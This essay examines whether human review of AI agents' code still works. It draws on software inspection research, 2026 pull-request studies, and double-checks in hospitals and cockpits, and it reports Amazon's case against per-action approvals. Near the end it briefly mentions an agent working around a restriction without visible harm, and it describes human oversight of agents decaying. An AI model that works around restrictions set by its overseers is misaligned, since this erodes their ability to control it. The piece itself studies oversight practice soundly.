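Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of agents' code as the months went by. How much that matters depends on what careful review would have caught. Researchers have measured this since the 1970s, mostly on code that people wrote. Their studies also show how slowly reviewers have to read to find many defects, and this pace limits how many lines a team can check in a day.

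### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Code review began as a formal meeting. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how programmers at IBM ran one. A team had about four members: the designer, the programmer, a tester, and a moderator who preferably came from an unrelated project. Each member first studied the material alone, using checklists and a ranking of errors found in recent inspections. At the meeting, one member went through the program until the team had covered every branch of its logic. When someone spotted an error, the moderator noted it and the team left the repair for later.

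Fagan reports that inspections of the design and code of a 4,439-statement program at the insurer Aetna found 82% of its known errors. Early testing found the rest, and no more appeared in acceptance testing or six months of use. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, including inspections, compared with the 62 predicted by the company's estimating software. This was a single program by two programmers, and the 82% figure excludes errors that nobody noticed, so the true catch rate may have been lower. Still, the result suggests that a well-prepared team reading every line can find most of the errors.

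This kind of review takes many hours of staff time. For operating-system code, Fagan recommended planning for 125 lines an hour in individual preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. For a team of four, this comes to about 59 person-hours per 1,000 lines, not including time for fixes. The faster rates at Aetna imply about 13.

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* tested whether using more people in inspections finds more defects. For each of 88 inspections, the researchers drew one, two or four reviewers at random from 11 experienced developers, and had two separate teams inspect some of the code. These changes had no significant effect on the rate of finding defects, though some combinations made inspections take far longer. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives managers little reason to expect that adding a second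 reviewer, as Amazon's 90-day reset required, will catch many more defects.

Many teams now use a lighter form of review, in which a colleague reads the change on screen and leaves comments. In an early large study of this method, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change over 10 months, for a total of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. Smart Bear, which sold Cisco the review software, published the results on CM Crossroads in 2006. Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a review went over 200 lines. Smart Bear recommended reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concluded that someone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

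These limits are useful rules of thumb, but the evidence for them is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Conley explains in a blog post about the study that the tool's own defect records were unreliable, so the researchers counted defects in 300 of the reviews themselves. They counted any change to the code that would not have happened without the review as a defect. Large changes may also contain more moved or renamed lines, which have fewer faults to find. Cisco's rule ensured that every change was reviewed, but it did not keep the reviews to a workable size. By Smart Bear's own totals, the average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times its recommended maximum.

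In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied four releases of three open-source projects and counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release. After allowing for factors such as a component's size, complexity and past defects, they estimated that low review coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component. Low participation, meaning that reviewers barely engaged with the changes, was associated with up to five.

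Coverage was a significant factor in only two of the four releases. One reason may be that three of the releases had over 95% of their changes reviewed, leaving little difference to measure. Even so, 19% of components in one of those three, version 5.0.0 of the Qt framework, had defects after release. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), also found a link between later defects and reviewers' expertise in the code they reviewed.

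These are correlations, and a component whose maintainers discuss every change may be better for other reasons too. But they suggest a limit to what a manager can achieve by ordering people to review everything. The order can raise coverage immediately, but it can't make reviewers knowledgeable or get them to engage with what they read.

Security flaws seem especially hard for reviewers to catch. In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them.

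### Most of what reviewers find isn't a bug

Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior. Correcting them made the code easier to understand and change.

Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), found a similar gap between aims and results at Microsoft. They watched 17 developers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for doing reviews. Yet comments about defects were a small share of the total, and most of those concerned minor slips in logic. Reviews also spread knowledge around the team, kept people aware of each other's work and produced better solutions.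 (The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out any bug that a reviewer reported in one line and the author fixed without replying.)

Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of code review was understanding the change and the reason for it. Someone who already knows the code has less to work out, which is consistent with the link between expertise and later defects.

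Organisations order exhaustive review after an incident to prevent another one. Most review comments are irrelevant to that goal, so the number of comments is a poor measure of safety.

The other benefits may matter more when an agent has written the code. A person who writes a change understands at least some of it, but an agent's change may reach the main code without anyone understanding it. Review is then the team's last chance to learn how its software works before something breaks. This is a good reason to keep reviewing agents' code even if agents make fewer mistakes than people, though it doesn't require anyone to read every line.

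### How people review agents' code now

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular code repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Most of the rest had reviews only from other AI agents, and people had visibly taken part in only 16% of the total.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging trend across 2,860 repositories that had received pull requests from both agents and people. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them without human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to 13%.

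The two results are compatible because one is a share of pull requests and the other a share of repositories. Suppose ten repositories receive 1,000 agent pull requests. One receives 610 and reviews none, while the other nine review all of the remaining 390. Then 61% of the pull requests go unreviewed, but only 10% of the repositories review none.

They also cover different periods. Duma and colleagues used the same collection of pull requests as Yu and colleagues, which ends in summer 2025. Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review at about that time, close to the 61%. By February 2026 the unreviewed share had dropped to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests written by people. The 61% is therefore probably out of date, at least for projects like these.

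Someone may have reviewed a pull request without leaving a record. Duma and colleagues had to count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including any that a maintainer read closely and merged without commenting. The developer who directed the agent may also have read the code before opening the pull request. The gap between agents and people nearly disappears within the same repositories, where people visibly took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those written by people.

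A record of a review also doesn't prove that somebody looked carefully. Duma and colleagues' count of human reviews includes comments such as "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on other people's work. According to *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, half of people's line-by-line comments on agents' code are 11 words or fewer.

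Agents' code also gets less independent review. The table shows who took part in reviewing merged pull requests in Agarwal and colleagues' sample, averaged across projects over the whole period.

| Who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or whoever directed the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
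| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the second row supports opposite conclusions. If the agent is the author, the developer who directed it is an independent reviewer, and agents' code gets more independent review than people's. If the agent is only a tool, the developer is checking their own work. The truth is probably in between, because the developer is well placed to notice that the agent misunderstood the instructions but less likely to notice that the instructions were wrong.

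*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether review is keeping up. It covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use had a review from someone other than the author, and that share barely changed. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use. But comments per 1,000 lines fell by more than half, to 46% of the 2024 level for code without detected AI use and 36% for code with it.

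Regular contributors were also submitting far more code, with a median increase of 183%, so the drop may not mean that reviewers became less careful. Multiplying the two changes suggests that reviewers wrote perhaps 10% to 30% more comments than before, spread over about three times as much code. The estimate is rough because it combines a median for contributors with a rate for all pull requests, but it is consistent with reviewers working as hard as ever and having much more to read. It also helps explain how coverage can improve while reviews become less thorough, as Yu and colleagues found.

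So far, lighter review has not clearly led to more bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as people's, or less likely. But developers mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and reviewers had already rejected some of the worst changes, so the comparison doesn't show that agents would do as well on harder work or that the review was unnecessary.

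### Sixteen thousand lines a day

Reviewing every change takes a certain number of hours, however skilled the reviewers are. Suppose a team has eight engineers, and each engineer's agents write 2,000 lines a day, for a total of 16,000. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing everything takes 40 reviewer-hours a day, or five hours per engineer. Requiring two reviewers doubles this to ten hours each, more than a working day. A Fagan inspection of the same code, even at Aetna's faster pace, would need about 26 people working full time.

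Five hours of review could fit into a workday, but it exceeds the two two-hour sessions that Fagan advised as a daily maximum. He had noticed that most inspection teams found fewer errors after two hours and recovered after doing something else. At four hours a day each, the eight engineers could review 12,800 lines. At a more comfortable two hours, they could review 6,400, or 40% of what the agents wrote.

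Engineers who spend more time reviewing have less time to direct agents, so the agents may write less. Suppose an hour of directing yields 250 lines of code, and reviewing them takes 0.625 hours. Without review, an engineer could direct agents for a full eight-hour day and produce 2,000 lines. With one reviewer per change, each engineer would direct for 4.9 hours and review for 3.1, and output would fall by 38%, to about 1,230 lines. With two reviewers per change, it would fall by 56%, to about 890.

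That loss may be acceptable for software that controls a pacemaker, but for most teams it would remove much of the reason for using agents. It also depends on agents stopping when nobody is directing them. If they keep working while the engineers review, the team produces more code than it can check, and unreviewed changes pile up.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, so a team should use its own figures. Lines of code are a poor measure of risk. An engineer can skim an automatically generated file, while 50 lines of payment code might deserve an hour. Even so, two reviews of everything would be a small burden only for a team that reads very quickly or uses agents very little.

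### Why delays grow so quickly

A queue can form even when a team has enough reviewers on average, because changes arrive in bursts and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest model, one reviewer handles changes in order, and both the arrivals and the review times vary at random. The average time between submitting a change and getting a decision is then

average review time × 1 / (1 − utilisation),

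where utilisation is the share of the reviewer's available time that the work takes up.

At 80% utilisation, a change takes an average of five times as long as the review itself, including the wait. At 90% it takes 10 times as long, and at 95% it takes 20. If a review takes an hour, moving from 80% to 95% raises the average delay from five working hours to two and a half working days. At 100% the queue keeps growing for as long as work keeps arriving.

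The team with 40 hours of review to do each day needs to set aside 50 reviewer-hours to run at 80% utilisation, or about 42 to run at 95%. A manager who cut those eight extra hours as waste would make delays four times as long. The model's estimate of the delay is too high for a team that shares one queue, since whoever is free can take the next change, but delays still rise steeply as the team approaches full load.

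Real review times have risen in a way that fits this pattern. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers' median time to respond to an agent's pull request rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half, while they wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the extra time was mostly waiting. In the simple model, a rise in utilisation from 80% to 94% would be enough to produce an increase of that size.

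Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. Much of that was probably an improvement, since a change merged after 20 minutes may have had no review. But the median for people's own pull requests also rose, from about five hours to eight. Agents' code may be taking up the same reviewers' time, although the data can't show that this caused the increase.

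Even requesting a particular reviewer is associated with a longer wait. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers nearly 50,000 pull requests in Galaxy, an open-source project for scientific computing. Those with a requested reviewer took a median of 0.64 days to merge, compared with 0.28 days for the others. Developers merged about 87% of the pull requests with a requested reviewer and 86% of the others, so the requests don't seem to have led to many more rejections. They may still have led to better code, and the wait may be longer because people request reviewers mainly for difficult changes.

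### Tired reviewers and fading skills

Reviewing agents' code seems to be more tiring than you would expect from the number of lines. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to help analyse 3,100 blog posts and online discussions about code review, and fatigue was a common complaint. One developer wrote that reading AI-generated code for a few hours was more draining than writing code for twice as long. Others found it hard to review code that nobody had designed, because there was no one to ask why it worked as it did. They had to reconstruct the purpose of a change before they could judge whether it achieved that purpose.

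Agarwal and colleagues used these accounts to build a theory of how heavy workloads harm review. Reviewers with too much to read start to skim. They also lose the motivation to review well, partly because reviewing takes time from the programming that many of them prefer. Both make reviews shallower, so faults get through, and the team may respond by ordering even more review.

This theory still needs testing, and its evidence comes from what people chose to write in public, which overrepresents those with strong opinions. But it adds a reason to expect that reviewing everything could make the important reviews worse. In 1976, Fagan warned of a related problem, that teams under immediate pressure would postpone or skip inspections unless managers scheduled them like any other work.

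Over years, the larger danger is that people lose the skills they need to check the machine's work, as Bainbridge described. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI weren't significantly faster on average, and they ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, which are the skills that code review requires. However, the experiments tested people learning something new, so they don't show that an experienced engineer's existing skills will fade.

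Reviewing might help maintain those skills. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample say that reading agents' code has made them better at spotting subtle bugs. But a reviewer who skims gets little of that practice, and a junior engineer who has never built a similar system may not know what to look for. If skimming weakens the skills that careful review depends on, a team could become less able to check its agents even while it records all their output as reviewed.

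Some people at the leading AI companies have already stopped reading most of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until somebody can. Nobody has tried this, and enough qualified auditors would be hard to find, but an audit would test whether people understand the code, which a pull request approval does not.

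### Smaller changes, better tests and clearer explanations

Defenders of code review can reply that teams should make it easier before giving up on it, most obviously by making changes smaller. If agents submit changes half the size, each takes about half as long to review, and at the same utilisation the average delay per change also halves. Smaller changes are also more likely to stay under the 200 to 400 lines that Smart Bear recommended.

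Smaller changes don't reduce the total review time, though. At 400 lines an hour, 16,000 lines take 40 hours however the team divides them. Splitting a change can also hide a fault in how the pieces work together. Asking agents to write less code would help more directly. There may be room for this, since Agarwal and colleagues cite a study that found AI-written code to be more verbose.

Better tests can take over some of the work, because they run the same way on every change. They are particularly good at showing when a change has broken something that used to work. But tests only cover what somebody thought to check. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of the faults that got past the automatic checks. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can also build the same misunderstanding into both.

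A team that relies on tests should therefore review them carefully, but many projects do the opposite. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without human review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. If a team reviews other code less closely because it relies on the tests, a bad test can let many bad changes through. Skipping review of the tests still looks safe because they don't run in the finished product.

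The value of asking agents to explain their work is harder to judge. At Cisco, programmers added notes to guide the reviewer in about 15% of reviews, and according to CM Crossroads reviewers found hardly any defects in those. The programmers may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only that the code matched the description. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code.

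It's unclear whether this carries over to agents. An agent might find some of its own mistakes while explaining a change, but it can also explain incorrect code fluently. Several practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample say polished code already makes reviewers less careful, and a polished explanation could do the same. A sensible precaution is for reviewers to decide what a change should do, and what could go wrong, before they read the agent's explanation.

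*Who Pays the Review Cost* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that they generally did not reject a pull request just because AI had written it. Their willingness to review it depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and evidence beyond automatic checks that it worked. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work that the contributor skipped. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

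These requirements would shift more of the checking to the developer who directed the agent, who already knows what the change is for and can often check it faster than a colleague. They would also slow the supply of new changes, because developers would have to understand each one before asking anyone else to read it.

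## What happens to added safety checks over the years

Agents are too new for anyone to know how well a rule for reviewing their output works after ten years. But hospitals, airlines and software companies have kept extra checks for that long, and researchers have measured some of them. These older checks are the best evidence available on whether a rule adopted after an accident still works once few people remember the accident, although a nurse checking a dose is doing a different job from an engineer reading code.

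### How a check can survive on paper

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite years of evidence that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage, but when engineers first found some in 1981, they investigated, judged it tolerable and flew again. Each safe return made the next damaged seal easier to accept. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance: a group comes to accept as normal what it once treated as a warning under its own standards. The engineers in her account mostly followed NASA's procedures, including the reviews and paperwork, while the standard they applied slipped. An audit of whether the reviews had taken place would therefore have found little wrong.

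Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account in 1997. He described work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation loses too much money, staff have too much to do, or accidents happen. Managers' efforts to save money and staff's efforts to reduce their workload both push work towards the accident boundary. Everyone can see costs and workload daily, but the accident boundary is usually invisible until somebody crosses it. Extra layers of protection can make this drift easier, because neglecting one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

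The same thing could happen to code review. Suppose one change in 1,000 is harmful and a team reviews 20 changes a day. If the reviewers start to skim and their catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, they will notice the time saved that same day, but only one extra harmful change will get through about every eight months.

The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan explain why an organisation might keep a check that no longer catches anything. They distinguish safety work, meaning whatever people do in the name of safety, from the safety of work, meaning how safe the job is. *Smoke screen safety*, a post by a critic of theirs, lists their four kinds of safety work: affirming that safety matters, proving it to outsiders, following rules, and changing the work environment. Only the last changes the hazard. An order to review everything can do the first three even if the reviewers stop nothing,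 and a manager facing angry customers may value it for that alone. The critic objects that safety is really about helping people to tackle risk, not about any of these four. Even if that is so, distinguishing safety work from the safety of work helps in judging a review rule, because a record of completed reviews is evidence only of safety work.

Added checks can become what Rae, Provan and colleagues call "safety clutter", which *SHINE safety clutter position paper* defines as procedures, documents, roles and activities that accumulate in the name of safety without making operational work safer. *What is safety clutter?*, the notes to a podcast episode, explains that clutter can arise when two activities do the same job, when a procedure specifies far more than the task needs, or when a rule spreads to work it was not meant for. For example, a two-reviewer rule meant for a payment system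 becomes clutter if it is later applied to the staff lunch menu.

Researchers studying safety clutter in construction found that companies found it easy to add requirements, particularly after incidents, but hard to remove them. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that serious events often led to blanket requirements that applied well beyond their original context. One safety coordinator said of an outdated policy, "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now."

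Suspecting that a safety check is clutter is easier than proving it. A check that has stopped nothing for two years may be useless, but there may have been nothing to stop, or the check may have made people more careful beforehand.

### Two nurses, one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before the first nurse gives it to a patient. The check is independent if the second nurse works through the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer, and primed if the first nurse tells or shows the second what to expect.

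For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues sent observers to watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses completed one for 94% of those. A compliance audit would have looked good, but only 36 of the checks, 1% of the required total, were independent.

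The required checks made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check than without one, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether checks work when done properly. For the other 1,577 doses a check was optional, and nurses chose to do one 416 times. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses, a significant difference. Nurses may have known which doses needed a second look, or the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, so the required ones took about 355 hours in total.

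Westbrook and colleagues measured one period in one hospital, so they couldn't tell whether the checks had decayed or had never been independent. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of how checks decay. In 230 hours of observation on three English children's wards, nurses rarely had the time or the staff for an independent check. The paper describes the usual check as "performative at best". One nurse reasoned much as the NASA engineers had about their seals, and saw no reason to go through the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

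Sutherland and colleagues also found what looks like clutter. At one hospital, a single nurse could check a salbutamol inhaler, but two had to check it if it came with a yellow spacer, a tube that makes the inhaler easier to use. A medication safety officer there said the children's service had immediately refused when asked if it wanted to drop the two-nurse rule for medicines taken by mouth.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, lists the usual reasons why checks lapse: interruptions, crowded medicine rooms, heavy workloads and no second nurse nearby. New graduates were also less likely to check when senior nurses skipped it, and junior nurses were reluctant to challenge a senior's work. At one British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time but independently checked the dose calculation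 in fewer than a third of cases. The calculation probably takes more thought than any other step, and it is where an independent answer would be most useful.

A rushed check may catch nothing. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the nurses' double checks caught none of the 29 errors that had already occurred but had not yet reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses discussed the step that was wrong and still didn't notice the error. Catching none of 29 errors suggests a catch rate below about 10%, although few checks take place under this much pressure.

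Experts disagree about what to do with such results. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors more than single checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that all seven studies that had tested for an effect found fewer errors with a double check, and that most of the 13 had not separated independent checks from primed ones. Both points are fair, and they are consistent with a small benefit that the studies, most of them weak, could not measure reliably.

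One older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 without. At the pace Westbrook and colleagues measured, 1,000 checks take 107 hours, so preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That is worthwhile to prevent a fatal chemotherapy overdose, but not a late vitamin tablet. ISMP accordingly recommends that hospitals keep a few independent checks at the most dangerous points, and advises against requiring them even for all high-alert drugs, which are those most likely to cause serious harm when misused.

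*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, offers some evidence for checking everything. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug. But units with no second check did not report frequent errors significantly more often than units that checked every drug. If checking every drug had produced the difference, the units that checked nothing should have done worst. The difference may instead reflect how well units notice and report their errors.

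### Why incident reviewers rank double checks low

American hospitals often review serious incidents with a method called RCA2, short for "root cause analysis and actions". It includes a ranking of remedies, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) publishes as its *Action Hierarchy Tool*. Double checks are among the weaker actions, along with warnings, training and new policies, because they rely on people remembering to do the task correctly. The stronger actions change the surroundings. One of IHI's examples is replacing revolving doors at a hospital entrance with powered sliding ones so that fewer patients fall. The new doors remain as effective over time, even when the hospital is busy.

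The ranking is based more on reasoning about how remedies work than on measured results, and a strong remedy can still be badly designed. At one of the wards that Sutherland and colleagues observed, labels wouldn't scan, so nurses overrode the barcode system meant to enforce the second check. The ranking also allows double checks. IHI recommends that each review produce at least one strong or intermediate action, so a hospital can add a check while it works on something better. The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, warns in its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* that weaker actions alone are unlikely to produce lasting improvement. It asks for every action to be measured, either by whether staff carried it out or by whether it worked. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for hospital risk managers, recommends auditing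 for 12 to 18 months of sustained adherence.

Westbrook and colleagues would have missed the problem they found if they had measured only adherence. A company that required review of agents' changes could likewise report 100% adherence for 18 months without learning what share of the faulty changes its reviewers caught.

### The second person in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. In *SIB 2015-04* (2015), EASA called the recommendation temporary and promised to review it as the investigation progressed.

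EASA then surveyed the industry. Pilots sent 86% of the 3,784 responses, so the agency also analysed a smaller sample that gave more weight to airlines, national authorities and trade associations. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports that 165 of the 268 respondents in this sample did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, while 81 did. Respondents who saw new risks mentioned weaker security, distraction, extra work for the cabin crew and a lack of clear procedures for the flight attendant in the cockpit. In July 2016 EASA let each airline decide, based on an assessment of its own risks. RTÉ reported that the agency had softened its position after talks with industry representatives.

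On 18 May 2026 EASA restored its recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites several incidents with a lone pilot, the latest on a Lufthansa flight in 2024, and now emphasises the danger that a pilot left alone may fall ill behind a locked door. The agency still considers this very unlikely. But it had ten more years of experience to draw on, from countries such as the United States, China and Japan that require two people and from European airlines that had chosen to keep the practice. It concluded that the risks introduced by the second person had not outweighed the risk of a pilot being locked out.

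The 2016 survey measured opinions, many of them from people who were implicitly distrusted under the rule, while the 2026 decision could be based on the record of airlines that had followed the rule. An organisation that drops a review rule because engineers hate it may be making the same mistake, unless it has found out what the reviews were catching.

The new version also fixes some of the old one's faults. In 2016 OPSGROUP's *Minimum cockpit occupancy* said that flight attendants often learned to open the cockpit door in a five-minute exercise and then forgot how. EASA now wants airlines to define the second person's duties, provide training for them and choose cabin crew with more than a year's experience. The new version is still a recommendation, and national authorities can accept an alternative that an airline shows to be equally safe.

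This check may also last better than most because, like holding one of two keys, it requires little vigilance compared with reading a thousand prompts. The second person only has to be present, notice an obviously incapacitated pilot and open a door.

### Approval boards in software

Many large companies have long required a manager or an outside committee, called a change advisory board, to approve changes to live software. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has surveyed software professionals about these rules. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim report that teams needing outside approval released changes less often and took longer to get them into use and to recover from failures. Their changes failed just as often as other teams' did. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better overall. DORA's 2019 report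 again found no sign that teams with formal outside approval had fewer failures.

A board might not help because a committee that meets weekly knows less about a change than the people who wrote it, and because teams that have to wait tend to bundle changes together, which makes faults harder to find. But the data come from surveys in which respondents estimated their own failure rates, and people who answer a survey about modern software practices may favor those practices more than most. Companies with fragile systems or a history of disasters are also more likely to set up a board, so their failure rates might be even higher without one. And an average failure rate is weak evidence of whether a board prevents one catastrophe a decade.

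The finding is therefore evidence against sending agents' changes to a distant committee, but not against review by a colleague, so it has little bearing on a rule like Amazon's, which requires two reviews per change.

### Checks that have lasted

Surgical checklists show how much a check's results can depend on how an organisation introduces it. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items. The surgical team stops before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes and colleagues published the first large trial in 2009, covering eight hospitals in eight countries. After the hospitals adopted the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% and serious complications from 11% to 7%.

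Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to use a surgical safety checklist. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after its introduction, with over 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, even though the hospitals reported almost complete compliance.

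Defenders of the checklist blamed the way hospitals had used it. The physician Lucian Leape argued that many Ontario teams had probably ticked the boxes without doing the checks, and that three months was too short a time to change how a team works. Local teams in the 2009 trial had been trained and observed. But the trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the observation or from other changes at the hospitals. The Ontario figures are compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving seen in 2009.

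South Carolina provides better evidence of what happens over several years. Its hospitals could join a programme that included training, support from senior staff and help adapting the checklist. In the 14 that completed it, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the other 44 hospitals did not significantly change. Hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme are probably better run than most, so the checklist may not explain all of the improvement. The results still contradict the idea that every added check turns into box-ticking.

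Research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents, supports the same conclusion. In the 1980s Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, where young and frequently changing crews land jets on a moving deck. The crews train constantly and watch one another's work, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and the sailor received a formal commendation the next day. By contrast, if colleagues groan when an engineer holds up a release over a suspicious change that turns out to be harmless, they teach everyone to approve the next suspicious change.

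The researchers chose these organisations because they had good records, so we can't tell which of their habits produced those records. A navy can also assign far more people to each task than a software company can. *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk published by WorkSafe Queensland, draws a lesson from them that applies more widely: managers should doubt whether their safety activities work and go to see how people actually carry them out.

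The checks that seem to last are short, and the people doing them know exactly what to look for and can stop the work without asking permission. An order to review everything an agent does rarely produces checks like these.

### Brandwine's case against approving every action

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, applied the idea of normalised deviance to AI agents. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he argued that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, and eventually misses a real emergency.

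Brandwine offered no measurements, but others' results fit his prediction. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and Yu and colleagues' reviewers approved more of agents' code over the months. His example mixes two problems. The nurse has learned from experience that most alarms mean nothing, and equipment that raised fewer false alarms would help. Vaughan's engineers had real warnings and explained them away, so fewer false alarms would not have been enough. Approval prompts mostly create the nurse's problem. The engineers' problem arises when, for example, a team sees an agent work around a restriction, finds that it did no harm and lets the agent carry on.

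Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted on Eric's behalf, not that Eric acted himself. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is responsible, even if they approved none of its steps. Amazon combines this with technical limits on what each agent may do, and Brandwine admits that none of it is foolproof.

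Amazon isn't neutral on this question, because it sells agents and would benefit if customers stopped approving each step. The same is true of Google and Microsoft, whose executives have made similar arguments. Moore (2026) reports in *Get the foundation right* that Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said in November that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI. Still, the evidence on repeated approvals largely supports Amazon's argument.

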